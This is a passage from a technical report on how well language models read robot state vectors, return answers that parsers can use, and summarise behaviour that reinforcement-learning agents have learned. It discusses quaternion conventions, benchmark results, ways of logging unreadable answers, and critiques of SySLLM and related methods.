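Lu and colleagues found some evidence that longer states are harder for models. When the models had to predict whether each number in the next state would rise, fall or stay the same, they were right in 31 to 41 per cent of cases on MountainCar, which has two numbers. On Acrobot, a swinging two-part arm with six numbers, they were right in less than half of 1 per cent. These scores appear to count a prediction only when every number is right. Even so, if all six numbers change, guessing "rise" or "fall" at random would be right for all six about 1.6 per cent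 of the time. But Acrobot's physics is also more complicated, so the longer state may not be the only reason for the lower score. A model could also read all six numbers correctly and still be unable to predict the next ones.

Irrelevant numbers can also interfere. The numeracy survey describes a 2024 test, GSM-Symbolic, in which adding irrelevant numerical information to word problems lowered some models' performance by up to 65 per cent. The model handled the unneeded height and rotation in the Ant prompt, but a full state vector would add another 32 unneeded numbers.

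Labels help, at least on simple tasks. When Lu and colleagues numbered the steps in the MountainCar history, GPT-3.5's accuracy in predicting the next action rose from 75 to 81 per cent, and the smaller Llama model's rose from 59 to 69 per cent. On Acrobot, numbering made little difference and sometimes lowered the score slightly. Removing the task description lowered most scores on both tasks, even though the recorded numbers stayed the same.

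### Which way up is the Ant?

The quaternion in the Ant prompt, [0.9770, 0.1942, 0.0884, 0.0012], fits two very different postures, depending on the order of its numbers. The scalar, w, is the cosine of half the rotation angle. The other three numbers, x, y and z, are the direction of the rotation axis multiplied by the sine of half that angle.

To find out whether the robot is upright, we need the angle between its own "up" direction and the true vertical. The cosine of this tilt is

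1 − 2(x² + y²).

If the scalar comes first, then x = 0.1942 and y = 0.0884:

1 − 2(0.0377 + 0.0078) = 0.909, so the tilt is about 25 degrees.

If the scalar comes last, then x = 0.9770 and y = 0.1942:

1 − 2(0.9545 + 0.0377) = −0.984, so the tilt is about 170 degrees.

Both calculations are correct, and both use the numbers exactly as they stand.

Rho and colleagues ran the Ant in Isaac Gym, which puts a quaternion's scalar last, according to NVIDIA's *Transferring Policies from Isaac Gym Preview Releases*. Read in that order, the four numbers mean the Ant is on its back. They may well have come straight from the simulator, since the state vector that Rho and colleagues list for the Ant gives rotation as three angles. *Tensor API*, a copy of Isaac Gym's documentation, says that Isaac Gym itself records the state of a robot's main body as 13 numbers, including a four-number quaternion.

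However, a lean of 25 degrees is a much more ordinary posture for a walking robot. If the values are placeholders, as the impossible height suggests, whoever typed them in may have had the other order in mind. We can't tell from the published prompt which order was intended. Looking up the simulator's convention is therefore not always enough, because the numbers may have passed through other code before reaching the prompt.

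Mix-ups of this kind are easy to make. NVIDIA warns users that the reinforcement-learning tools in Isaac Gym's successor, Isaac Sim, put the scalar first, so anyone moving a policy from Isaac Gym has to reorder the numbers. Both orders can also occur in one project. *Coordinate Frame and Rotation Conventions*, NVIDIA's guide to its SONIC robot code, specifies that the scalar comes first everywhere except in some data-processing scripts, which use a common mathematics library that puts the scalar last.

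Conventions for positions vary too. In the simulators that the SONIC guide covers, z points up, but in common file formats for recorded human movement, y does. If y pointed up, the height in [6.5, −0.5, −0.3] would be −0.5 instead of −0.3. Joint order can also vary. Isaac Sim lists joints level by level, which for the Ant would put the four hinges at the torso before the four further down the legs. In a list that went leg by leg, the second number would belong to a different hinge.

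Even a model that is good with numbers could not tell which quaternion convention applies. It could guess the usual one, or point out the ambiguity if the prompt allowed it, but the Ant prompt requires one fixed sentence. Adding a few words to the prompt, such as "quaternion in the order x, y, z, w", would remove the ambiguity. Adding the three numbers for the direction of gravity, which are in the state vector but not in the prompt, would probably remove it too. Measured relative to the torso, the third of these would be about −0.91 for the leaning Ant and +0.98 for the upside-down one.

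### How reliable current models are

The small models of 2026 are far more accurate than the Llama 3 model that kept dropping minus signs. Atta-Duncan gave five open-weight models 3,600 short problems about volumes, lengths and speeds. The smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, has half as many weights as the smaller Llama model, yet it answered more than 99 per cent of the plain versions correctly with step-by-step reasoning turned off. None of these quantities is negative, so the test can't directly show that sign errors have gone away.

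Atta-Duncan then rewrote the same quantities in other ways, such as 8.23 × 10³ for 8230 or 200 cm for 2 m. The systems had answered 97 to 99.6 per cent of the plain versions correctly, but got a problem right in every version only 85 to 98 per cent of the time. (These figures include right answers that the original scoring program couldn't read. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) likewise separates errors of arithmetic from errors of format.)

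Mistral Small 4 did worst when the units changed. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 70 per cent, and 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten. An error of this kind could turn a torso height of 31 cm into 3.1 metres. With scientific notation, the accuracy of the two versions of Qwen3.5-9B dropped from nearly 100 per cent to about 90, although some of that loss may come from answers that reached the length limit. GPT-OSS-20B, the only system that used step-by-step reasoning, was the most consistent, but it is also a different model with a higher length limit, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

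Atta-Duncan tried to catch these errors by asking the same question in several notations and treating disagreement between the answers as a sign that one was wrong. This worked no better than rewording the question, and it produced many more false alarms.

Leading models' remaining errors come more often from inconsistency than from inability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when a group counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants. All five could solve every group at least some of the time.

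The questions are not a fair sample of everyday requests, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Only 12 of the 544 are plain arithmetic. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the error rate for a prompt like the Ant's, which should be much lower. But even a low error rate matters when a program needs thousands of descriptions. If a model got one in a thousand wrong, about ten of the descriptions for the Ant's 10,201 whole-unit positions would be false. Because Rho and colleagues' program stores and reuses each description, a false one would come back every time a robot reached that position. Running the program again would give the same answer, so the error would look consistent.

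Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. This is a reason to give a leading model the coordinates when they are available, even if a picture seems a more natural way to show a robot's posture.

Models released at about the same time still differ in how well they handle longer calculations. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars. The usual task is to calculate the force in a bar. All 13 models solved 49 of the problems, but those released in July 2026 scored from 64.5 to 95.5 per cent overall, and the three with open weights scored between 65 and 74 per cent. When Claude Fable 5.1 failed, it typically stopped reasoning well before it reached its length limit and gave a complete but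 incorrect answer. *TrussTutor-Bench* suggests that the model spent too little effort on problems it treated as routine. If so, state descriptions may be vulnerable too, because describing an Ant's position thousands of times is routine work.

Predicting the next state is much harder than reading the current one. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well 20 models predict, in text, the next state of an environment after an action. Four of the strongest passed 83 to 94 per cent of the cases in which the action failed or was blocked, but only 19 to 45 per cent of the normal cases, in which it worked. In the normal cases, models rarely predicted an error. Much more often, they correctly predicted success but got the resulting state wrong. The benchmark doesn't test robots' joint angles and velocities, so its scores are only a loose guide to how well models predict robots' states. Still, models are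 sometimes prompted to write one sentence about a robot's present position and another about what it is likely to do next, and a model that gets the first right may well get the second wrong.

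## Why does an answer come back in the wrong form, or answer a different question?

A model can read every number in a prompt correctly and still return something that the next program can't use. The answer may be right but in a form that the parser doesn't recognise, or it may be readable but answer a different question. The second error is harder to catch because the parser usually accepts the answer.

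### One position, two forms

Rho and colleagues published two robot-arm prompts, one for pushing a cube north and one for pushing it in any direction. Both contain the same coordinates, with the cube at [0, 1.0, 0.2]. Both also ask for the x and y position after the keyword "Description:" and leave a blank for the numbers. The position is written as "0, 1.0" in the sample answer to the northern prompt and as "[0, 1.0]" in the sample answer to the general one.

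The general prompt also asked for a sentence beginning "The cube's x, y position is", but the model wrote "The object's x, y position is", probably because the prompt calls the cube an object everywhere else. Small departures like these from the requested wording are called template drift here.

They didn't matter to Rho and colleagues' parser, which keeps whatever follows the keyword. Stricter parsers would treat the two forms differently:

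| What the parser does | "0, 1.0" | "[0, 1.0]" |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all text after "Description:" | accepts | accepts |
| Splits the text at the comma and converts each half to a number | accepts | rejects, because "[0" is not a number |
| Reads a list in JSON, a common data format | rejects, because there are no brackets | accepts |

A parser that required the words "The cube's" would reject the general prompt's answer, which is correct because there is only one object on the table. Requiring the object's name would make sense in another demonstration by Rho and colleagues, where the arm faces four objects, including a banana and a can of meat, and "the object's position" would be ambiguous.

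A looser parser accepts more answers but may pick out the wrong part. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had a small model answer 1,319 school maths problems once, then marked the saved answers with three parsers. Taking the last number in each answer gave a score of 90.37 per cent, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87 per cent. A looser search for phrases such as "answer is" gave only 54.59 per cent, because it sometimes took a number from the middle of the working.

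The last-number rule performed best in that comparison, but it would fail on the Ant. The model's sample answer gives the robot's y-coordinate as "less than 0" and then its location as the southern area, so the last number in the answer is the threshold, 0.

Some programs hide the failure by recording a default answer. In *Causal-Audit* (2026), models choose between two options, A and B. If the code can't find a choice, it uses a second prompt to extract one, and if that fails, it records A. A program that did this for the Ant might record every unreadable answer as "northern".

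### What happens when unreadable answers are dropped

Another common approach is to discard the unreadable answers and calculate results from the rest. This is safe only if the discarded answers resemble the others, and in the robot-arm task they may not. The sample answer is very short when the cube has moved, but when the cube is still at the origin, the model writes out a distance calculation before it reaches the keyword. A limit on answer length would therefore mostly cut off answers about unmoved cubes.

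Token limits can greatly affect a model's score. With a limit of 256 tokens, Verma's model ran out of tokens on 59.2 per cent of the maths problems and scored 51.55 per cent. With a limit of 1,024, it ran out on 0.2 per cent and scored 93.18 per cent.

Suppose a researcher collects descriptions of 1,000 states, of which 200 are hard to describe:

| | Easy states | Hard states | All states |
|---|---|---|---|
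| Right | 784 | 60 | 844 |
| Wrong | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Unreadable | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Dropping the unreadable answers gives an accuracy of 844 ÷ 900 = 93.8 per cent. But only 60 per cent of the readable answers about hard states were right. If 60 per cent of the unreadable answers were also right, the accuracy would be (844 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 90.4 per cent. Without that assumption, it could range from 84.4 per cent, if all the unreadable answers were wrong, to 94.4 per cent, if all of them were right.

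Dropping answers also changes the mix of states. Hard states made up 20 per cent of the original set but make up only 11 per cent of the remaining one. If the robot crouched in all the hard states and none of the easy ones, a summary of the remaining descriptions would give the rate of crouching as 11 per cent instead of 20, even if every description were correct.

In practice, unreadable answers cluster by prompt and by model. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) tested whether hints about a person's identity changed the housing that models recommended. One model's answers were unreadable 4.74 per cent of the time without a hint, but 2.37 per cent of the time when the hint was a particular name. In *AMEL* (2026), 7.09 per cent of 84,088 answers were unreadable, and more than two-thirds of these came from two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6. A strong model can therefore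 still give answers that a particular parser can't read.

Answers that are missing for other reasons cause the same problem. In an experiment where many calls to the models failed, *MIRROR* (2026) measured how much a change in set-up reduced one model's failure rate. Leaving out the missing answers gave a reduction of 72.9 per cent, while counting them as wrong gave 55.5 per cent.

Counting every unreadable answer as wrong mixes a model's accuracy with how well it follows the required format. In a document classification test, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports 9 unreadable answers out of 38,377 for one model and 2,771 for Mistral 7B. Excluding the unreadable answers raised Mistral's accuracy by about three percentage points.

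When unreadable answers are very rare, how a study handles them hardly matters. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) had only 15 in 61,459 calls. When they are more common, a sensible approach is the one in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which retries an unreadable answer once and then records it as missing. It also recalculates the results with every missing value set to whatever would most weaken the conclusion.

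### Keywords, schemas and retries

A keyword such as "Description:" is the simplest way to make answers easier to parse, but a model may write it more than once. In early tests for *Hearsay or Fact?*, models sometimes put an extra "Probability:" in a heading, or gave their estimates in the body and again at the end. The researchers' parser uses the last "Probability:" in the answer. If no valid number follows it, the parser reports a failure instead of using an earlier estimate, which might have been provisional.

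A schema gives more control by listing the fields an answer must contain and the type of each. In constrained decoding, software enforces the schema as the model writes by blocking any token that would break it. A schema for the cube could require one number for x, another for y and the word "cube" as the subject. This would prevent problems with brackets and changes of wording.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested constrained decoding on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights. Without constraints, four of them followed the schema in 78.6 to 92.9 per cent of tasks. With constraints, all five followed it every time. But an answer that follows the schema can still be useless. One model, asked to write an email, filled the body with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

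Researchers disagree about whether format requirements make answers less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a large loss of accuracy in three models with fewer than 2 billion weights. On short puzzles, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid answers from 61.5 to 100 per cent but lowered the share of right answers from 19.7 to 11.0 per cent. In a calendar task, enforcement lowered one model's accuracy from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent, even though its answers were valid with or without it. Nearly all of its errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

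Chavan's small models became more accurate with constraints, partly because many of their original errors were in formatting, such as a price written as text instead of a number. One of Ray's three models also improved, for a similar reason. So a schema helps most when bad formatting is the main problem.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that, for larger models, most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a format in the prompt, whether or not software enforced it. Verma blames the enforcement instead. The six open-weight models that Lee and colleagues tested lost accuracy on average, but three recent commercial models lost little or nothing from the request alone.

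Part of the apparent loss was a parsing problem. On maths questions, the marking code missed many correct answers because it couldn't handle the formatting around them. When Lee and colleagues had a language model do the marking, the average loss shrank from 10.1 to 6.6 percentage points.

One of the three commercial models was Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found that the same model's accuracy on hard maths fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent when it had to answer in JSON. Fan's prompt required a long structure with several fields, and many answers hit the length limit, which explains much of the drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy barely fell on the same test. Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on competition problems, a difference of only seven answers out of 133.

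In Fan's test, answering in JSON changed each model's score on easy school problems by at most four percentage points. Checking whether y is below 0 is even easier, so a schema should barely affect a current model's accuracy on the Ant task. It is more likely to lower accuracy on the cube's distance calculation, especially for a small model.

Lee et al. and Fan both recommend letting the model reason freely first and format its answer afterwards. The Ant prompt already allows this, because the model can write its working before the keyword. A schema with only a "description" field would prevent it, unless the model could reason before starting the formatted answer.

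Another option is to have the model retry. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* (Kwon, Di Palo and Johns, 2024), GPT-4 wrote movements for a real robot arm, either as code or as a list of positions. If the software couldn't parse an answer, it sent the error message back to the model and asked for a correction, up to three times. All of the code eventually ran, but some of the lists were still unreadable after three corrections.

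Adding the error message to the prompt matters because, at temperature 0, sending the same prompt again will usually produce the same answer. But Kwon and colleagues' method retries only after an error, and a 180-minute meeting is valid, so the software would accept it the first time. Ray says that retries in general can repair malformed answers but not wrong ones.

### Two answers that both obey the prompt

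Sometimes the prompt is ambiguous about which question the model should answer. In the northern robot-arm prompt, an unmoved cube at [0, 0, 0] meets two conditions. The model should give the cube's coordinates if its y is 0 or more, and its distance from the hand if it is at the origin. "The object's x, y position is 0, 0" and "The distance is 6.53 units" are therefore both correct answers under the prompt. The model gave the distance, as the researchers intended, perhaps because the rule about the origin is more specific.

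Ordinary code could easily do the opposite if a programmer copied the prompt's three rules in order (south, north, origin) and applied each one only when the earlier ones had failed. The program would never reach the origin rule, because every y is either below 0 (south) or not (north). If the researchers used this program to compute the ground truth, it would mark the model's intended answer as wrong.

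Under the general prompt, the model should give the coordinates if they differ from the origin's and the distance if they match. Exactly one of these conditions always holds, which avoids the overlap. The northern prompt would avoid it too if the rule about the origin came first and the others started with "otherwise".

A researcher can look for overlaps before sending any prompts. A short program can go through a range of states, including borderline ones such as y = 0, and count how many conditions each state meets. A count of two means the rules overlap, and a count of zero means the model has no instruction for that state.

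### Readable answers to the wrong question

A model can also answer the wrong question when the prompt is clear. These invented examples show four substitutions that matter for robots:

| What the model gives instead | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The task instead of the state | Where is the cube? | The arm has to push the cube north. |
| A reason instead of a location | Where is the Ant? | It is heading for its goal. |
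| A judgement instead of an action | Which way did the car accelerate? | It made a sensible choice. |
| The wrong object | Where is the cube? | It is at 6.5, −0.5. (This is the hand's position.) |

Lee and colleagues found that when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to answer maths problems in XML, a data format, the model often filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." This followed the format but only restated the task. The model's accuracy was about 59 percentage points lower than when it answered freely.

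Answering with a reason instead of a location is especially misleading, because it replaces a description of the Ant's state with an explanation that the Ant's coordinates can neither confirm nor refute.

A judgement can also be true but omit what the reader wanted to know. In MountainCar, driving left may well be sensible, but "a sensible choice" could equally describe driving right. Asking the model to choose from the car's three possible actions would make such an answer less likely.

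An answer about the wrong object is easier to detect, because a program can compare it with every position in the prompt. If the model gives the hand's coordinates for the cube, it probably copied the wrong line. If the answer matches no position in the prompt, the model more likely misread a number.

The form of the question can change the answer too. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gave models the same text about cause and effect but varied how they had to answer. On one set of cases, a model with 7 billion weights scored 0.263 when it had to say yes or no to whether one thing caused another, and 0.988 when it had to choose which of the two was the cause. So it may be worth testing "Is the robot in the north or the south?" against "Is the robot in the south?"

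### How to log each failure

A single "failed" category would hide all these differences. It is better to save the model's full answer and check, in order, whether it is complete, whether the parser can read it, whether it answers the question and whether it is true. Suppose the cube is at [0, 1.0, 0.2], the hand is at [6.5, −0.5, −0.3] and the question is where the cube is:

| Answer | Log entry |
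|---|---|
| "The object's x, y position is [0, 1.0]." | correct, with a change of wording |
| "The cube's x, y position is 0, −1.0." | wrong answer |
| "The cube's x, y position is 6.5, −0.5." | different question: wrong object |
| "The distance is 6.69 units." | different question, although true |
| The coordinates in a form that the parser rejects | unreadable |
| Working that stops before "Description:" | incomplete |

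The distance in the fourth row is correct, since √(6.5² + 1.5² + 0.5²) = √44.75 ≈ 6.69. Ray's log has separate categories for malformed answers and valid but wrong ones, which is much better than counting all failures together. But it has no category for a true answer to a different question, so this distance would be recorded as wrong.

Each category may need a different repair, such as a higher length limit for incomplete answers, a better parser for unreadable ones, and a clearer prompt for answers to a different question. Only the wrong answers are direct evidence that the model misread or miscalculated something. Each count should be reported as a share of all queries, including those with unreadable answers. The log should record the state and the number of retries so that clusters of failures are easy to find.

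Verma recommends testing the parser on hand-labelled examples. The answers that the parser cannot read deserve particular attention, because a person can often read them. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), an automatic labeller sorted 120 model answers into "fair", "unfair" and "unclassifiable". It marked 11 as unclassifiable, but by human judgement eight of those belonged in one of the other two categories.

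## Can a language model say what a robot has learned to do?

Suppose a language model describes every state in 50 runs of one Ant skill, each 1,000 steps long, and makes no mistakes. That gives 50,000 correct descriptions, far too many to read. To summarize them as "this skill walks north", someone has to decide which runs to record, how often the Ant must do something before it counts as typical, and what to leave out. The summary can therefore be misleading even when every description behind it is correct.

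### How a fall disappears

Suppose the skill walks north in 98 per cent of runs, but in the other 2 per cent the Ant trips and lands on its back. On average, 50 runs will contain one fall. If the fall takes 20 steps, only about 20 of the 50,000 descriptions (0.04 per cent) will mention it. A model asked for the main pattern in one sentence will probably leave the fall out. "This skill walks north" is a good name for the skill, but it would be dangerous to rely on it as a summary when planning to run the skill on a real robot near stairs.

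The recorded runs may not include a fall. If each run has a probability p of ending in one, the chance that n independent runs contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02, that chance is 90 per cent for 5 runs and 36 per cent for 50. A 95 per cent chance of recording at least one fall requires 149 runs.

Long recordings don't fit into one prompt, so researchers summarise them in layers, which loses more detail. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model cuts each agent's trajectory from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000, then condenses 36 of these summaries into about 10,000 tokens in total. That leaves an average of fewer than 300 tokens per trajectory. The first layer's prompt includes a specific request for anomalous behaviour, which should help because later layers can't recover anything the first one drops.

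Descriptions can leave it unclear where even a single run ended. Salehi and Doncieux published three descriptions of one route through their simulated room, each in a different style. One ends with the robot looping back to the fan, another with it returning to the cabinet, and the third with it circling back past a statue. Some of these places may be close together, but the researchers measured the robot's behaviour by its final position, so that was the fact the descriptions most needed to preserve. The final position itself records little about the run, because a robot can reach the same spot by many routes.

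A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a rare failure as typical. Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, had a model with 20 billion weights read recorded runs of a simple policy and revise the policy's numbers. In one version, the model received the best, median and worst of 20 runs. On CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, 304 of its 1,000 revisions lowered the reward. In 233 of those (76.6 per cent), the model's reasoning mentioned the worst run, and that run was worse than the median. But a model that receives a run labelled "worst" will often mention it even when its revision helps, so this count alone doesn't show that the worst run caused the bad revisions.

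A case from the game Pong is more convincing. The three runs scored 2, 3 and 3, and the average over all 20 runs was 2.95. The model wrote that "the policy never moved" in the worst run. It changed six numbers to fix this, which brought the average down to 0.15.

Abu Hara and colleagues replaced the three runs with the median run and statistics such as the average reward and the number of failures. They also told the model to leave a policy almost unchanged if it already worked well. After both changes, harmful revisions on CartPole fell from 30.4 to 13.7 per cent. The instruction probably accounts for some of this improvement, but the statistics would also be useful in a summary. The median run of the imagined Ant would show only a walk to the north, and the statistic "fell in 1 of 50 runs" would add the fall.

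### SySLLM

SySLLM is the most thorough attempt to have a language model summarise learned behaviour. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine agents. Seven of them operate in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. Three of these seven have to find a key and unlock a door; one has a wide view, one can see only a 3 × 3 area, and one acts at random. The other four avoid moving obstacles, get past lava, open a red door before a blue one, or find a way through walls. The last two agents operate in Crafter, a larger world inspired by Minecraft, where one has learned to collect resources and the other acts at random. The nine agents have no joint angles to interpret, so their states are much easier to put into words than the Ant's.

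An annotator describes each observation and action in words, such as "move forward". The program stores these descriptions with the reward and the episode number, for 50 episodes per MiniGrid agent and five per Crafter agent. It then puts the record into a prompt that also describes the task and asks for a concise summary. If the record is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises those summaries.

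The model, gpt-4-turbo, writes several candidate summaries. Another model turns each candidate into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The program averages the vectors, ranks the candidates by their distance from the average, and picks the one in the middle of the ranking. Admoni and colleagues chose this rule because candidates near the average tend to be general, while those further away are more specific. But the rule doesn't compare any candidate with the record. If all the candidates share an error, the chosen one will contain it, and if only one candidate mentions a rare failure, the program will probably pick a different one.

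*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, prints one summary in full. It describes the agent with the wide view, and most of it sounds sensible. In it, the agent goes to the key, picks it up and heads for the door, usually within 15 to 25 steps. The measured average was 20.25. However, the summary refers to "70 episodes", when the researchers had recorded 50. The prompt gives 70 as the maximum length of an episode, so the model seems to have used the wrong number.

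The summary also reports "no evidence of the agent being stuck". In 500 test episodes, the agent unlocked the door 93 per cent of the time. At that rate, 50 episodes would contain three or four failures on average, with only about a 3 per cent chance (0.93⁵⁰) of none. The record therefore almost certainly included episodes in which the agent spent all 70 steps without opening the door. It may have been wandering rather than stuck, so the statement could be true. But the prompt called for success rates, and the summary doesn't give one or mention the failures, which were omitted in much the same way as the Ant's fall.

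Another sentence attributes the agent's decisions to "a limited perception range", which forces it to move closer to distant objects to detect them. According to the 2025 paper, this agent could see every cell in front of it. (The 2026 version gives it a 7 × 7 window, which would make the sentence less wrong.) The model may have taken the idea from the prompt, which suggested that the agent might see only part of the grid. Its summary of the agent with the 3 × 3 view contains nearly the same sentence, which is true of that agent, so a reader couldn't use it to tell the two agents apart.

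### Agreement with experts

To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. The students watched a two-minute video of each agent they assessed and wrote their own summaries, following nearly the same instructions as the model. The researchers then split all the summaries into individual claims and compared them, giving 1 point for a match and 0.5 for a partial match.

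Recall is the share of an expert's claims that also appear in the model's summary. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the experts either made themselves or agreed with when they read them. Averaged over eight agents, recall was 0.840 and precision was 0.839.

The paper describes both scores as "consistently above 0.8", but in its own table recall was below 0.8 for three agents and precision was below it for two. The lowest recall, 0.687, was for the agent with the wide view. The three experts' recall scores for that agent were 0.500, 0.643 and 0.917. People who watch the same video evidently disagree about what belongs in a summary, so there is no single correct list of claims to compare the model with.

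These scores measure how much the model and the experts agree. If a failure is too rare to appear in a two-minute video, the experts can't mention it, and leaving it out doesn't lower the model's score. Reading a reasonable claim may also make an expert more willing to accept it.

The researchers also compare claims with measured performance, which is closer to testing whether the claims are true, but the measurements sometimes match the claims only loosely. For the lava task, they support the claim that the agent "jumps gap consistently" with a success rate of 100 per cent. MiniGrid agents can't jump, so this one must have walked through the gap. The success rate would have been the same either way, so it can't show whether the agent jumped.

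### Preferred but no better

Admoni and colleagues also compared SySLLM's summaries with video clips chosen by an existing method, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This method looks for states in which a wrong action would be costly. It calculates the importance of a state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward if the agent takes action a in that state, and the maximum and minimum are over all possible actions. At the top of a staircase, the best action might be worth 10 and the worst −50, for an importance of 60. On open floor, the values might be 10 and 9, for an importance of 1. The method also avoids clips that are too similar. It could well keep the moment before a rare fall, as long as the estimates are good and falling costs the agent some reward.

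In the user study, 192 people watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated both kinds of summary. Text scored higher on all eight questions, and 75.5 per cent of participants chose it as the better way to understand the agent's overall behaviour.

The same people then received either text summaries or clips, and had to match each summary to one of three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly for any of the three agents, though a study of this size could miss a small difference. For the agent with the 3 × 3 view, the people who had read text were significantly more confident in their choices.

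This test is also fairly easy to pass with a faulty summary. A summary could contain several false claims and still make it obvious which video shows the agent that moves at random.

Several participants commented that they liked the text because it explained why the agent behaved as it did, which suggests one reason for their preference. One wrote that it had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using", such as always turning right at a wall. But the agent's policy is a neural network and contains no such code. The right turns are a pattern that the language model found in the recorded episodes, so the participant had read a summary of the agent's behaviour as an explanation of it.

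### Finding the phases of a gait

SySLLM's annotator could use ready-made words such as "key" and "door". A running robot's movements don't divide into such obvious units, so someone has to identify the units first. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) did this for HalfCheetah in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, using 5,000 states from five runs of one trained policy.

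Their program placed similar states close together on a two-dimensional map and grouped them into clusters. To decide how many clusters to use, it measured how predictable the next cluster was from the current one. For each cluster i, it calculated

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the share of states in cluster i that lead to cluster j at the next step. A low value means that the robot nearly always goes on to the same cluster. The program tried every number of clusters from 2 to 20, and ten gave the lowest average.

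The researchers, without using a language model, looked at images from each cluster and described them as phases of a stride, such as flying, landing on the front leg and pulling in the rear leg. The clusters, numbered from 0 to 9, form two cycles. In one, the robot returns from phase 5 to phase 0, and in the other it goes through four more phases first, with an extra landing and jump. Phase 5 led to phase 0 in 276 cases and to phase 6 in 244, so its H is about 0.87. Phase 7 almost always leads to phase 8, so its H is only 0.03.

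The description "The cheetah runs forward with a regular stride" would hide this fork. Yasui and colleagues fitted a simple model to the policy's actions in each phase. In phase 5, the body's tilting speed mattered much more when the robot was about to take the longer cycle. An average over the whole run would hide this apparent link, because phase 5 accounts for only 11 per cent of the states and tilting speed also matters in phases 2 and 4.

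The paper concludes that the policy "internally" acquired these phases, but the clusters come from the robot's states, not from activity inside the network. A body with two legs and springy joints may fall into a cycle under many different policies. The simple models account for between 61 and 90 per cent of the variation in the policy's actions. Nobody changed the tilting speed to see whether the robot would switch cycles. The phases are therefore useful for summarising the robot's behaviour, but they don't yet explain the fork.

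Another approach is to choose the gait before training. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), language models write specifications that four-legged robots are then trained to meet. With specifications from one model, Qwen, the robot kept up at every speed tested when gaits were prescribed, but failed at 1.6 metres per second and above when they weren't. With specifications from a GPT model, the result was the reverse. A gait name chosen before training describes what the designers wanted, so someone still has to check that the trained robot moves that way. Keeping up with a commanded speed doesn't show that it does.

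### Regions the robot formed for itself

A person chose the category "southern area" and put it into a prompt. STAR, a learning algorithm, forms its own categories while it trains an Ant. It groups positions into regions according to where the Ant can get to from them, and splits the regions further as training goes on. A summary based on these regions might be closer to how the system plans its route, but it would require translating labels like "region 19" into ordinary language.

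*Can LLMs Translate Human Instructions into a Reinforcement Learning Agent's Internal Emergent Symbolic Representation?* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) tested this translation in two simulated settings. In Ant Maze, the robot walks through a corridor that doubles back on itself. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a pit and cross over it. For each setting, the study used four sets of regions from different stages of training. The finest set for the maze had 23 regions. The prompt gave a language model the map, a list of neighbouring regions and an instruction such as "move right past the wall, then up, then left". The model had to answer with the sequence of regions along the way.

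Turning an instruction into regions is the reverse of labelling, where a model has to describe a trajectory in words. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. An instruction such as "go right, then up, then left" already picks out what matters, whereas a model that summarises a trajectory has to decide this itself.

The researchers scored each answer with Google-BLEU, a measure from machine translation. In its usual form, it counts all the runs of one to four consecutive items that the answer shares with the correct sequence. It then divides this count by the number of such runs in the answer and by the number in the correct sequence, and takes the lower result. Suppose the correct route is 5 → 11 → 2 → 3 → 4 and the model leaves out region 3:

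| Length of run | In the correct route | In the answer | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 7 |

The score is the lower of 7 ÷ 10 and 7 ÷ 14, which is 0.5. Leaving out one of five regions halves the score, so 0.5 doesn't mean the Ant would reach its goal half the time. Ma and colleagues didn't run the Ant on the models' routes.

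These are the average scores in the maze over four attempts:

| Model | Coarsest regions | Second set | Third set | Finest regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| GPT o3-mini | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

The paper's text states that all the models scored above 0.5 across the tasks, but Claude 3.7 scored 0.34. All four models are now well out of date, so the differences between them matter less than the general drop in scores as the regions became finer.

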